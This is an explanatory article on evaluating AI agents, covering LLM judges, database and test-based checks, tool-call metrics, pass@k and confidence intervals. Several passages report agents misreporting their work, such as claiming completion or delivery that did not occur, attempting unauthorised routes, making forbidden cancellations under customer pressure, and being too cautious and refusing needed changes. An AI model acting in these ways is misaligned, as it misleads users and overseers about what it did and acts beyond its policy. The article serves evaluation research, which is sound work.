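# LLM judges and hard metrics in the evaluation of AI agents

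## What is graded when an AI agent finishes a task?

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. Companies use agents to write code, research questions, operate desktop programs and deal with customers. Anyone who builds or buys an agent needs to know how often it gets the work right, but having people check every piece of work is slow and expensive, so much of the checking is automatic. Either a program inspects the result, or a second language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, reads the record of the work and gives a verdict. A hard metric is a number, such as the share of tasks completed, that a program computes from logs or from its inspections of results.

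A chatbot produces only text, so only the text can be graded. An agent also changes things, for example by editing files, issuing refunds or canceling flights. It then usually describes what it did, and the description can be wrong.

### The parts of an evaluation

The vocabulary is now fairly settled, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines most of it. An airline's customer service desk can serve as an example. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built τ-bench, a set of tests in which an agent has tools for reading and changing a company's database, a written policy to follow, and a customer to talk to, played by another language model. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended it, and its airline has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In one of the airline's 50 test cases, a customer wants to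 cancel a reservation that is more than 24 hours old. The customer says the airline has already approved the cancellation, but the policy forbids it, so the agent should refuse.

That test case is a task, which has a defined starting point (the database, the policy, the customer's instructions) and criteria for success. One attempt at it is a trial. The same agent may refuse in one trial and comply in the next, so evaluators usually run several. The transcript, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "trace", is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state at the end of the trial, which here means the contents of the airline's database. A grader is whatever assigns the verdict. It may need a reference answer, which is the correct result written down in advance. Here it is a database in which the reservation still stands.

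A trial's result depends on the language model, but also on the surrounding software, as Anthropic points out, and on the simulated customer. Annotators reviewed 100 airline conversations for Barres and colleagues and found 13 in which the customer model made a mistake serious enough to keep the agent from completing the task.

### Closing message, transcript and database

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes a trial of the cancellation task in which the agent gave in. The agent called `cancel_reservation`, the database recorded the cancellation, and the conversation ended politely.

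If a grader sees only the agent's closing message confirming the cancellation, the trial looks like a success because the customer got what they asked for. The transcript shows that nothing in the conversation established that the conditions for cancelling were met, but a grader has to know the policy to notice this. The LLM judge in Im's study had the transcript without the policy, and it passed the trial. The database shows that the reservation is gone, but judging whether that is the right outcome requires comparing it with the reference answer. The benchmark's own scoring made that comparison and failed the trial.

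The closing message is the weakest evidence of the three. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for trials in which the agent claims completion but the state of the system contradicts it. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims in agents' final reports overstated the success of the task. One agent had to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. It reported that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, but its code stopped before it reached the indexes for tables whose keys were already in the new form. Neither percentage measures how often agents misreport, since both describe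 the make-up of failures or false claims that researchers had already found.

Grading only the final state can also miss false statements to the user. If the airline agent leaves a reservation alone but tells the customer that it has cancelled it, the database still matches the reference answer, and the customer expects a refund. *EnvOpt* (2026) records a real case in which the agent had to deliver some audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. In two trials, it tried a route before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. It acknowledged the failed attempt in one trial but told the user in the other that it had delivered the clips. The automatic check gave both trials full reward because it covered only the final state.

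### Code, model and human graders

A code-based check applies fixed rules without calling a model. It may compare the final database with the reference answer, run a test suite on software, or search the log for a particular tool call. A very small rule is enough to detect the forbidden cancellation. Im wrote one that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether a change occurred, and it classified the trial as a "premature commitment". Anthropic describes code-based checks as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. They are also brittle, because they fail valid solutions that don't match the expected pattern. Someone also has to specify what to expect. Benchmarks come with reference answers, but an airline using an agent usually has none for a new customer's request.

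An LLM judge can use such an answer but doesn't need one. The evaluator prompts a language model with the transcript, the outcome or both, and asks for a verdict or a score, often based on a rubric (a written list of criteria). A rubric for the airline task might ask whether the agent gave the reason for refusing and whether it stayed courteous under pressure. Judges can grade free text and open-ended work, which code mostly cannot. But they cost more than code, their verdicts may change from one run to the next, and evaluators need to compare them with human graders before relying on them. A judge can also assess only what the evaluator includes in its prompt. In Im's main experiment, the prompt included at most 600 characters of each tool result and left out the policy.

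Human graders, whether specialists or crowd workers, read the same material and judge it themselves. Evaluators usually test the other two kinds of grader against human verdicts, and only a specialist can judge some work, such as a medical summary or a legal memo. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators tend to give them only a sample of the work. They also disagree with one another, sometimes substantially.

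### Where LLM judges came from

LLM judges predate most of the agents they now grade. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare chat assistants on questions with no single right answer. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and mathematics. Writing a program to grade the replies was hardly feasible, and older metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, did not work for such questions either. So they had language models grade the replies in three ways: choosing the better of two answers, scoring one answer on its own, and grading with a reference solution in view.

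They then recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter its reasoning. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

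Newer models have barely raised the level of agreement found in 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the same questions, including leading models of early 2026. Excluding human votes for a tie, the judges matched between 79% and 85% of the votes. Agreement was much lower by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The improvement since 2023 is probably small because the votes record preferences, on which people themselves differ, and this leaves judges little room to improve.

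An LLM judge grading a chat answer can see the whole product, but one grading an agent has to work out from a record what happened elsewhere. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews one response to this problem, Agent-as-a-Judge, in which the judge has its own tools and examines the intermediate steps as well as the end product. The method's developers tried it on 55 AI programming tasks. In one comparison, it disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, against 31% for an ordinary LLM judge. The gap is large, but it comes from a single small benchmark of coding work, where the judge can open the files.

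### Structured and subjective requirements

Whether code can grade a task depends on what the task requires. A requirement is structured if someone can write down, before the trial, a condition on the recorded state that determines whether the agent met it. "The reservation is still active" is structured because it can be checked against one entry in one table. A requirement is subjective if no recorded value is enough to check it and somebody has to judge, as with "the agent explained the refusal clearly". These judgements are not arbitrary, since nearly everyone would fail an agent that answered the customer with a bare "no", but careful readers disagree about middling explanations.

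Both an agent's results and its conduct can include some things that can be checked against a structured record and others that require judgment. For example, whether the agent verified a customer's identity is a question about conduct that can be checked in the tool log. A market report is a result, but someone has to judge whether it is comprehensive because nothing in the file records that.

Many tasks contain both sorts of requirement. In an example from Anthropic, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code can confirm that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent called the identity check, that the refund was no more than $100 and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A judge with a rubric decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The cancellation task also has both sorts, since the reservation must remain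 in place and the customer should understand why.

Designers choose how much of this to count. A task in τ²-bench can use five kinds of criteria: the final database, assertions about specific conditions (such as a phone having service), information the agent had to give the customer, required actions, and statements in ordinary language such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". In the telecom part of the benchmark, assertions about the final state alone decide success, so an agent that gets the phone working receives full marks even if it confuses the customer.

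A requirement is not structured just because it is written down as a rule. Im and a second annotator separately labelled 120 trials with the policy in front of them. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of trials, but on whether it had complied with the policy in only 65%. They then met and settled on a narrower criterion, under which an agent complies if the final state complies, even if it corrected missteps along the way. When they labelled again, agreement on compliance rose to 74%. Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. "Follow the policy", applied to a whole conversation, evidently fails that test, though a specific rule such as "This reservation must not be cancelled" probably passes.

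### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same record. It is valid if its verdicts reflect what the evaluator meant to measure. Both properties are separate from the agent's consistency, since an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next even when the grader is perfectly reliable.

Code-based checks are reliable almost by construction, but they can still be invalid. On a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the one the designers had written down. The benchmark failed it, and regrading would give the same result. This is a false fail, in which the grader rejects a trial that the human reference accepts. The judge made the opposite error, a false pass, when it graded the forbidden cancellation.

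LLM judges can be just as consistently wrong. Im had a judge grade 2,160 airline and retail trials twice. It repeated its verdict on 98.2% of them but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. Norman and colleagues treat repeatability as necessary but not sufficient for a good judge. A judge that always prefers the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts depend only on the order of the answers. Two of the models they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but markedly preferred answers in one position. A judge of agents would have the equivalent fault if it passed every conversation that ended politely.

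More elaborate statistics have the same problem if they use only the judge's verdicts. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them and returned usable verdicts for 180. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, although the judge had erred on 4.72% of the items. In simulations with that error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality, so it mostly reflects the test material rather than the judge's reliability.

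Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, Zhu found that the judge's actual fault was leniency. It marked as present 10.4% of the items that answers lacked, and marked as missing only 0.1% of the items they contained.

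## Which outcomes can code check, and how?

Code can grade a trial only if the trial leaves a record that a program can read and someone has decided beforehand what that record should contain. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the available record varies from one set of tasks to another. For τ²-bench, a grading program receives the conversation and the state of the database before and after the trial. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it receives the repaired code and runs tests on it. For Terminal-Bench, in which agents do technical jobs from a command line, it receives only the files that remain at the end, so it cannot check how the agent did the work.

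When both the conversation and the database contain evidence about a requirement, Zhang and colleagues rely on the database, since the agent's own account is weaker evidence. Their checks use the conversation only for what the database does not record, such as whether the agent asked the customer to confirm before issuing a refund.

### Comparing the final database with a reference state

For a state comparison, the designers first list the actions that a correct agent would take. A program replays those actions on the starting database to produce the reference state, as *UniACE* (2026) describes. The agent works on a separate copy of the starting database. When its conversation with the simulated customer ends, the program compares the agent's database with the reference state, and the agent fails the trial if they differ at all. In the forbidden-cancellation task, none of the listed actions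 changes data, so the reference state is identical to the starting database.

This check compares only the final database with the expected one, so an agent may look up the reservation three times or ask needless questions and still pass. The comparison also detects side effects that nobody thought to list. If an agent cancels the right booking but also changes the baggage allowance on another one, the databases differ and the trial fails.

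The method assumes that each task has only one right end state. Barres and colleagues note that the simulated customer's instructions in the original τ-bench are worded carefully for this reason, and should leave a single path to a solution. Real requests are less precise. A customer who asks for "a morning flight" might accept either of two, but the reference state contains only one.

An agent can also do poor work and still leave a database that matches the reference. An agent that crashed before it read the customer's first message would leave the reservation in place, so it would pass the cancellation task if the database comparison were the only check. The comparison can also miss misconduct during the task. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found hidden policy violations in 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data, even where the final database matched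 the reference.

Code can instead check a few conditions rather than the whole database. Barres and colleagues did this for the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, which they built from small parts. Each part has a function that creates a problem (switch the phone to airplane mode), a function that solves it (switch airplane mode off) and an assertion about the final state (the phone has service). A program confirms that the problem persists until every solution step has been applied, and that the assertions hold afterward. By combining parts from 15 groups, they generated 2,285 tasks with working checks.

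Assertions accept any end state in which the named conditions hold, so they don't penalise an agent for finding a different solution. But they miss damage that the conditions don't cover. If an agent restored the phone's service but also moved the customer to a more expensive plan, it would pass unless an assertion checked the plan.

### Running tests on repaired code

Software projects often include tests that run part of the program and compare the result with the expected one. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses these tests to grade agents on real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. It builds each task from a report or request that the project's developers had already resolved, together with their fix and the tests they added.

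They then ran the project's tests on the code before and after that fix. A test that fails before and passes afterwards is a fail-to-pass test, and it shows whether a repair has solved the problem. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, and it checks that a repair hasn't broken something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library, where a function crashed when a user gave it the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test gives the function the same expression and checks that it returns the right fraction.

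The agent receives the report and the unrepaired code, but not the tests. When it finishes, the grading program applies the agent's changes to a copy of the code and runs both groups of tests. The agent has resolved the task only if all of them pass. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. The median task has 51 further tests, which check that existing functions still work.

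Sometimes the grading fails. The documentation for SWE-bench therefore separates trials in which the tests ran and failed from those that produced no result, and from likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started. An evaluator who counts all of these as the agent's failures will understate the agent's ability.

A repair passes if it produces the behaviour the tests check, however the code is written. The tests don't grade anything else, including whether the new code is readable. *StatePortal* (2026) studies repairs for which the project has no fail-to-pass test. The defects are visible on the screen, like a game object passing through a wall, but the software and its existing tests continue to run. SWE-bench excludes such repairs by design, so its scores are weak evidence of how well an agent can make them. Tests can also reject valid repairs by requiring details that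 the bug report never mentioned.

### Inspecting files and applications

Desktop and browser tasks rarely have one database that holds everything the agent might change. OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on ordinary computer systems, each with its own grading script. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes an OSWorld task as a plain-language instruction, a saved copy of a virtual machine with particular files and windows open, and a script that inspects the machine at the end and returns a score. According to Anthropic, these scripts examine files, application settings, database contents and the properties of elements on the screen.

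WebArena does something similar for websites. It checks the address and content of the page that the agent reached. If the task was to change data, it also checks the stored data. For example, it confirms that the shop's system contains the order, because a confirmation page alone is not enough.

Benchmark designers have to decide when a change counts as made. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages, requires what it calls a committed end state. In one task, the agent must filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros. To pass, it must choose the right filters and press that table's Apply button. The task file also lists similar-looking states that don't pass, such as the same filters set on the neighbouring table of orders.

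*OpenComputer* (2026) is more lenient. After the agent stops, the grading software tries to save the work in applications where saving matters, then runs its checks, so an agent that forgot to save may lose no points. Either rule is defensible, but the stricter one also tests whether the agent remembered to save, which matters to a user who could otherwise lose a document. *OpenComputer* also gives partial credit, since the score is the fraction of checks passed. An agent that passes four out of five checks earns 0.8, whereas an all-or-nothing script would give it zero.

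Such scripts need access to an application's internals, and they work only on results with a predictable form. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) takes 11.53% of its score from model-based evaluation, presumably because code could not check those parts.

### Matching an exact answer

Some tasks end in a short answer rather than a changed system, and a program can compare that answer with the correct one. Anthropic gives the example "What was Company X's Q3 revenue?" The program can require an exact match, use a pattern that allows for several spellings, or accept any text that is close enough. BrowseComp, a test of web research, uses questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify.

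The hard part is deciding which variations of a correct answer to accept. "$4.2 billion" and "4,200 million dollars" are the same revenue, but a character-by-character comparison rejects the second if the first is the reference. Evaluators usually convert both answers to a standard form or tell the agent exactly how to write its answer.

τ-bench and τ²-bench use a loose form of answer matching for conversations. Besides comparing databases, they can check whether the agent's messages contain a required piece of information, such as the total of a refund. This catches an agent that leaves the figure out, but a search for the figure also passes "I cannot refund the $120". Nor can answer matching reveal how the agent arrived at its answer, so a lucky guess earns the same score as careful research.

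### Comparing tool calls with an expected list

If there is no environment to run the agent's actions in, or if the actions are look-ups that change nothing, there is no final state to inspect. A program can still compare the tools the agent called with a list of expected calls. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this for 3,808 synthetic business workflows, using four separate scores.

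Let $E$ be the set of tools on the expected list and $G$ the set of tools the agent called. Tool selection penalises both surplus tools and missing ones:

$$\text{tool selection} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|G \setminus E| + |E \setminus G|}{|E|}\right)$$

Here $|G \setminus E|$ is the number of tools that the agent called although they are not on the list, and $|E \setminus G|$ is the number on the list that it never called. Coverage ignores the surplus and gives the share of expected tools that the agent used:

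$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Sequence accuracy compares the two lists position by position. If the expected list has $n$ calls,

$$\text{sequence accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of positions at which both lists have the same tool}}{n}$$

Parameter structure concerns the arguments, which are the named inputs to a tool, such as an order number. If the agent made $m$ calls,

$$\text{parameter structure} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

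where $s_i$ is 1 if call $i$ has exactly the expected argument names, 0.5 if it has all of them and some extra ones, and 0 if an expected name is missing or the tool is not on the list. An agent that makes no calls scores 1 on parameter structure by convention.

Suppose the expected calls for a refund are `find_order`, `verify_identity` and `refund`, in that order. The agent calls `verify_identity`, `find_order`, `refund` and `send_email`. It uses all three expected tools, so coverage is 1. It also uses one extra tool, so tool selection is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. Only `refund` is in the expected position, so sequence accuracy is 1/3. If the three expected calls have the right argument names, parameter structure is 3/4, because `send_email` counts as zero.

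This agent did nothing wrong. It should find the order and verify the customer before issuing the refund, but it can do either of those two steps first. The score is low because the expected list allows only one sequence. Verma and colleagues' workflows are graphs that record which calls must finish before others can start, but sequence accuracy doesn't use the graph.

The same formulas give the following scores for three other runs, which also use the right argument names for the expected tools. The last column is the plain average, which Verma and colleagues use when they need a single number.

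| The agent's calls | Tool selection | Parameter structure | Sequence accuracy | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity`, `find_order`, `refund`, `send_email` | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.69 |
| `read_policy`, `find_order`, `verify_identity`, `refund` | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| `find_order`, `refund` | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| `find_order`, `verify_identity`, `refund`, `refund` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

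The agent in the second row read the policy first, which shifted every later call by one place and reduced its sequence accuracy to zero. Its average score is lower than that of the agent in the third row, which paid out money without verifying the customer's identity. The agent in the fourth row issued the refund twice but has a perfect score, because two of the formulas ignore repeats and sequence accuracy stops at the end of the expected list. The metrics also ignore argument values, so refunding $1,000 instead of $100 would not change the score. Comparing databases would reveal both the duplicate refund and the wrong amount.

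A rule that `verify_identity` must come before `refund`, the one dependency that matters, passes the first two runs and fails the third. τ²-bench's action matching checks only that every action in the reference solution appears somewhere in the transcript, in any order. It would pass the first run, but it would also pass an agent that issued the refund before verifying the customer.

A human annotator checked the four scores for 120 of the hardest records in Verma and colleagues' own data and reached the same result as the program on 92.7% of the scores. Agreement was lowest for parameter structure, at 82.5%, because the annotator accepted extra arguments that the tool allowed but the formula penalised.

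### Was a write expected, and did one occur?

A much simpler check can be useful when an agent has the power to change stored data. Programmers call such a change a write. Im's rule-based check, which identified the forbidden cancellation, gives each trial one of four labels:

| Was a write expected? | Did one occur? | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct action | Pass |
| Yes | No | Missed action | Fail |
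| No | Yes | Premature commitment | Fail |
| No | No | Correct refusal | Pass |

The evaluator can also use the labels to see which way the agent erred. Missed actions suggest that it is too cautious or gives up early, while premature commitments suggest that it gives in to customers.

To determine whether a write occurred, the program searches the tool log for a call to a tool that can change data, followed by a result that is not an error. If the system rejected the call, no write occurred, so an agent that attempted a forbidden cancellation and failed still receives "correct refusal". In τ²-bench, a write is expected if the reference solution contains at least one action that changes data.

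"Correct action" therefore means only that some expected kind of change happened. An agent that refunds the wrong order, or refunds the right order twice, still gets this label. "Correct refusal" covers an agent that crashed at the start as well as one that explained the policy. Even so, the check caught all 11 forbidden writes that human annotators confirmed in Im's sample.

### What someone has to write in advance

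The write check needs a single yes or no for each task. Im suggests that a company without reference answers could set it by type of request. That would work for questions about opening hours, which should never change a booking. Cancellations are harder because the airline's policy permits some and forbids others, so the company would also have to write the policy's conditions in code.

A reference state requires much more work, because someone has to build a database, realistic tools and a policy, and then work out the correct actions for every task. Barres and colleagues had language models draft the telecom database and tools, and corrected the code by hand until it passed its tests. For desktop tasks, each script is usually specific to one instruction and one starting point. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that OSWorld has no automated process for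 verifying that its 369 task set-ups are feasible and coherent, so people have to check them.

Developers of existing software have already written tests for it, but few of these tests are suitable. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept 2,294, or about 2.5%, as tasks. Each change had to resolve a reported issue, change the project's test files and include at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails before the change and passes after it. Checking the quality of the tests then took considerable labour. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, and three developers labelled each task separately.

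Language models can now write some checks. Zhang and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 write a grading program from the task and its starting environment, without access to a solution or any agent's attempt. On τ²-bench, the model also had the designers' statement of what each task was meant to test. If the program crashed or passed an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting environment, the model could rewrite it once.

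After tasks and attempts on which the official checks looked unsound were removed, the resulting verdicts agreed with the official ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Kappa was only 0.47 and 0.55 on two sets of command-line tasks that had not been used in designing the system. When generated programs were wrong, they mostly rejected correct solutions. For an unfamiliar kind of task, a generated check is therefore probably best treated as a draft and tested on several different valid solutions before anyone trusts its failures.

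## Which numbers describe performance on structured tasks?

A grader gives one verdict per trial, and an evaluation may include thousands of trials. To compare agents, evaluators have to condense these verdicts into a few numbers. The main one is usually the completion rate, the share of trials that meet the task's success criteria.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or upgrading an employee's access to an internal application, and ran each model 20 times on every task. A trial passed only if it passed every check. Completion rates ranged from 0.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 66.5% for Claude Opus 5.

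A completion rate predicts fairly well how often an agent will succeed on similar work. But it counts all failures alike, so an agent that gave up at once scores the same as one that refunded the wrong customer. It also depends on scoring choices that readers may not notice. Li and colleagues count a crashed trial as a failure. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, passes any trial that scores at least 0.8 out of 1, so a trial with a small part missing can count as complete.

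### Partial credit

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Evaluators can count the final checks an agent passes, as OpenComputer does, and can also score the share of intermediate milestones it reaches. *FraudBench* (2026) mentions an earlier test set, ToolSandbox, that uses such milestones.

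Suppose a refund task has four equally weighted milestones: find the order, verify the customer, issue the refund and send a confirmation. One agent completes half its tasks and reaches no milestones on the rest, so its completion rate and average milestone score are both 50%. Another agent reaches every milestone except the refund on every task, so its average milestone score is 75% but its completion rate is 0%.

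Milestones are most useful to developers because they show the step at which an agent fails and can show progress on tasks that no agent yet completes. For a buyer, they are a poor substitute for the completion rate.

### Error rates and their denominators

An error rate is the share of trials, or of actions, that contain a specified kind of mistake. The denominator can change the conclusion.

Counts of failed tool calls can mislead when agents make different numbers of calls. In Li and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M2.5 had the fewest failed calls, at 0.99 per trial, against 2.10 for GPT-6 Astra. But it made only 5.56 calls per trial, while GPT-6 Astra made 11.47. About 18% of calls failed for both models, although GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3% of its trials and MiniMax-M2.5 almost none. The failure rate per call can help a developer find a confusing tool, but it is a poor guide to completion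 because a capable agent often reads the error message and tries again.

Li and colleagues analyzed 12 of the models and found unwanted side effects, such as an edit to another customer's record, in 34,575 trials. These made up 43% of the failed trials and 28% of all trials. The 43% figure helps explain failures, while the 28% figure is an estimate of how often a user would encounter the problem.

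The choice of denominator matters most for forbidden writes, such as the airline agent's cancellation. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, 10 of which require a refusal, and makes a forbidden write on four of those 10. Its error rate is 4% across all tasks but 40% across the tasks where the error was possible. The 4% applies only to this mix of tasks. A company that expects one request in fifty to require a refusal would get a better estimate from the 40%, which implies a forbidden write on about 0.8% of its requests.

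Im reports that agents running without extra safeguards made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline trials and 0.8% of retail trials. These percentages match 58 of 300 trials and 2 of 240, so the denominators seem to include tasks on which a write was correct. Some of the gap between the domains may therefore come from how many refusal tasks each contains. *ClawsBench* avoids this problem by computing its unsafe action rate on safety tasks alone.

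An agent that refuses everything makes no forbidden writes, so evaluators also need the rate of missed actions on tasks that require a change. Anthropic similarly warns that if a test covers only questions that need a web search, developers may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

### Success at least once and success every time

Two metrics summarise repeated trials of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has attempted a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the standard estimates for that task are

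$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials, and a binomial coefficient is zero if its lower number is larger than its upper number. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five trials and *k* is 3. There are 10 ways to choose three trials from five, and 4 of them leave out the failure, so pass^3 is 0.4. None of the 10 contains only failures, so pass@3 is 1. The evaluator computes both values for each task and averages them over tasks.

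Two hypothetical agents, both with a completion rate of 75%, illustrate why the order of these steps matters. The erratic agent has a 75% chance of success on every task, while the steady agent always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| | Completion rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Steady agent | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Cubing the overall completion rate gives 42% for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one. The agents also need different remedies. The erratic agent will often succeed on a second attempt, while the steady agent's owner could learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

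Real models differ in much the same way. The table below uses Li and colleagues' counts over 20 trials per task. "Mixed results" means the model passed the task in some trials and failed it in others.

| Model | Completion rate | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 65.9% |
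| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 25.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same completion rate, but GPT-6 Astra passed all trials on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 passed nearly every task at least once.

Published values of pass^k are not always comparable, because researchers estimate it in two ways. Li and colleagues use $(c/n)^k$ for each task, since the standard formula gives zero whenever *c* is smaller than *k* and so can't separate weak models on hard tasks. Their formula tends to overestimate pass^k. It gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.6%, although the model passed only 25.2% of the tasks all 20 times.

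*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the completion rate to compare the consistency of agents of different ability. When *k* is 3, the ratio is 0.56 for the erratic agent and 1 for the steady one. The ratio doesn't measure ability, since an agent that always succeeds on one task in a hundred and always fails the rest also scores 1.

Pass@k suits work in which someone can discard failed attempts, such as writing a program and keeping the version that passes its tests. It is misleading for an agent that acts on live data, because a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong order. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also shows that a script can match a model's pass@k without looking at the screen. The paper tested a script that repeated the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs. The script completed 71.1% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld,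 against 70.6% for the model. The paper proves that such a script's expected completion rate equals the model's pass@k if every trial of a task starts from the same state and the software responds identically. On the paper's own tasks, which vary the data and appearance of the apps, the script completed 6.9%, against 45.7% for the model.

For customer-facing agents, Anthropic recommends pass^k because users expect the agent to work every time. The score falls steeply as *k* grows, so it means little without the value of *k*.

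### How uncertain is a completion rate?

A completion rate comes from a limited number of trials, so evaluators usually report it with a 95% confidence interval. They construct the interval by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The simplest, the Wald interval, is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and *n* the number of independent trials. It fails badly when *n* is small or the rate is near 0 or 1. After three successes in three trials, it runs from 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the Wilson interval instead:

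$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For three successes in three trials, the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. In simulations with three trials, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. For the example of four forbidden writes in ten refusal tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%, so the example establishes little about the true rate.

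Both formulas assume independent trials. Repeated trials of one task share its instructions, tools and starting data, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If an evaluation has *M* tasks with *n* trials each, the standard error of the completion rate, in a formula equivalent to Li and colleagues', is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{M}}$$

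Here $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task *i*, $\tau^2$ is the variance of these rates across tasks, and the bar means an average over tasks. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the erratic and steady agents each attempt 100 tasks 20 times. Treating each agent's 2,000 trials as independent gives both an interval of ±1.9 percentage points. That is right for the erratic agent, whose success rate is the same on every task. The steady agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so it effectively has only 100 observations and its interval should be ±8.5 points. Adding tasks would narrow that interval, but repeating the same tasks more times would not.

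Most real agents fall between these extremes. A common measure of where they fall is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the steady one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of consistency, and *ClawsBench* found a value of 0.48 in a pilot. For Claude Opus 5, Li and colleagues' interval runs from 62.8% to 70.2%, or about ±3.7 points. Treating all 10,140 trials as independent would have given ±0.9 points.

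Evaluators usually obtain such intervals with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and keeps all the trials of each task it draws. It computes the completion rate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method on 15 tasks with five trials each, and notes that intervals computed over individual attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower.

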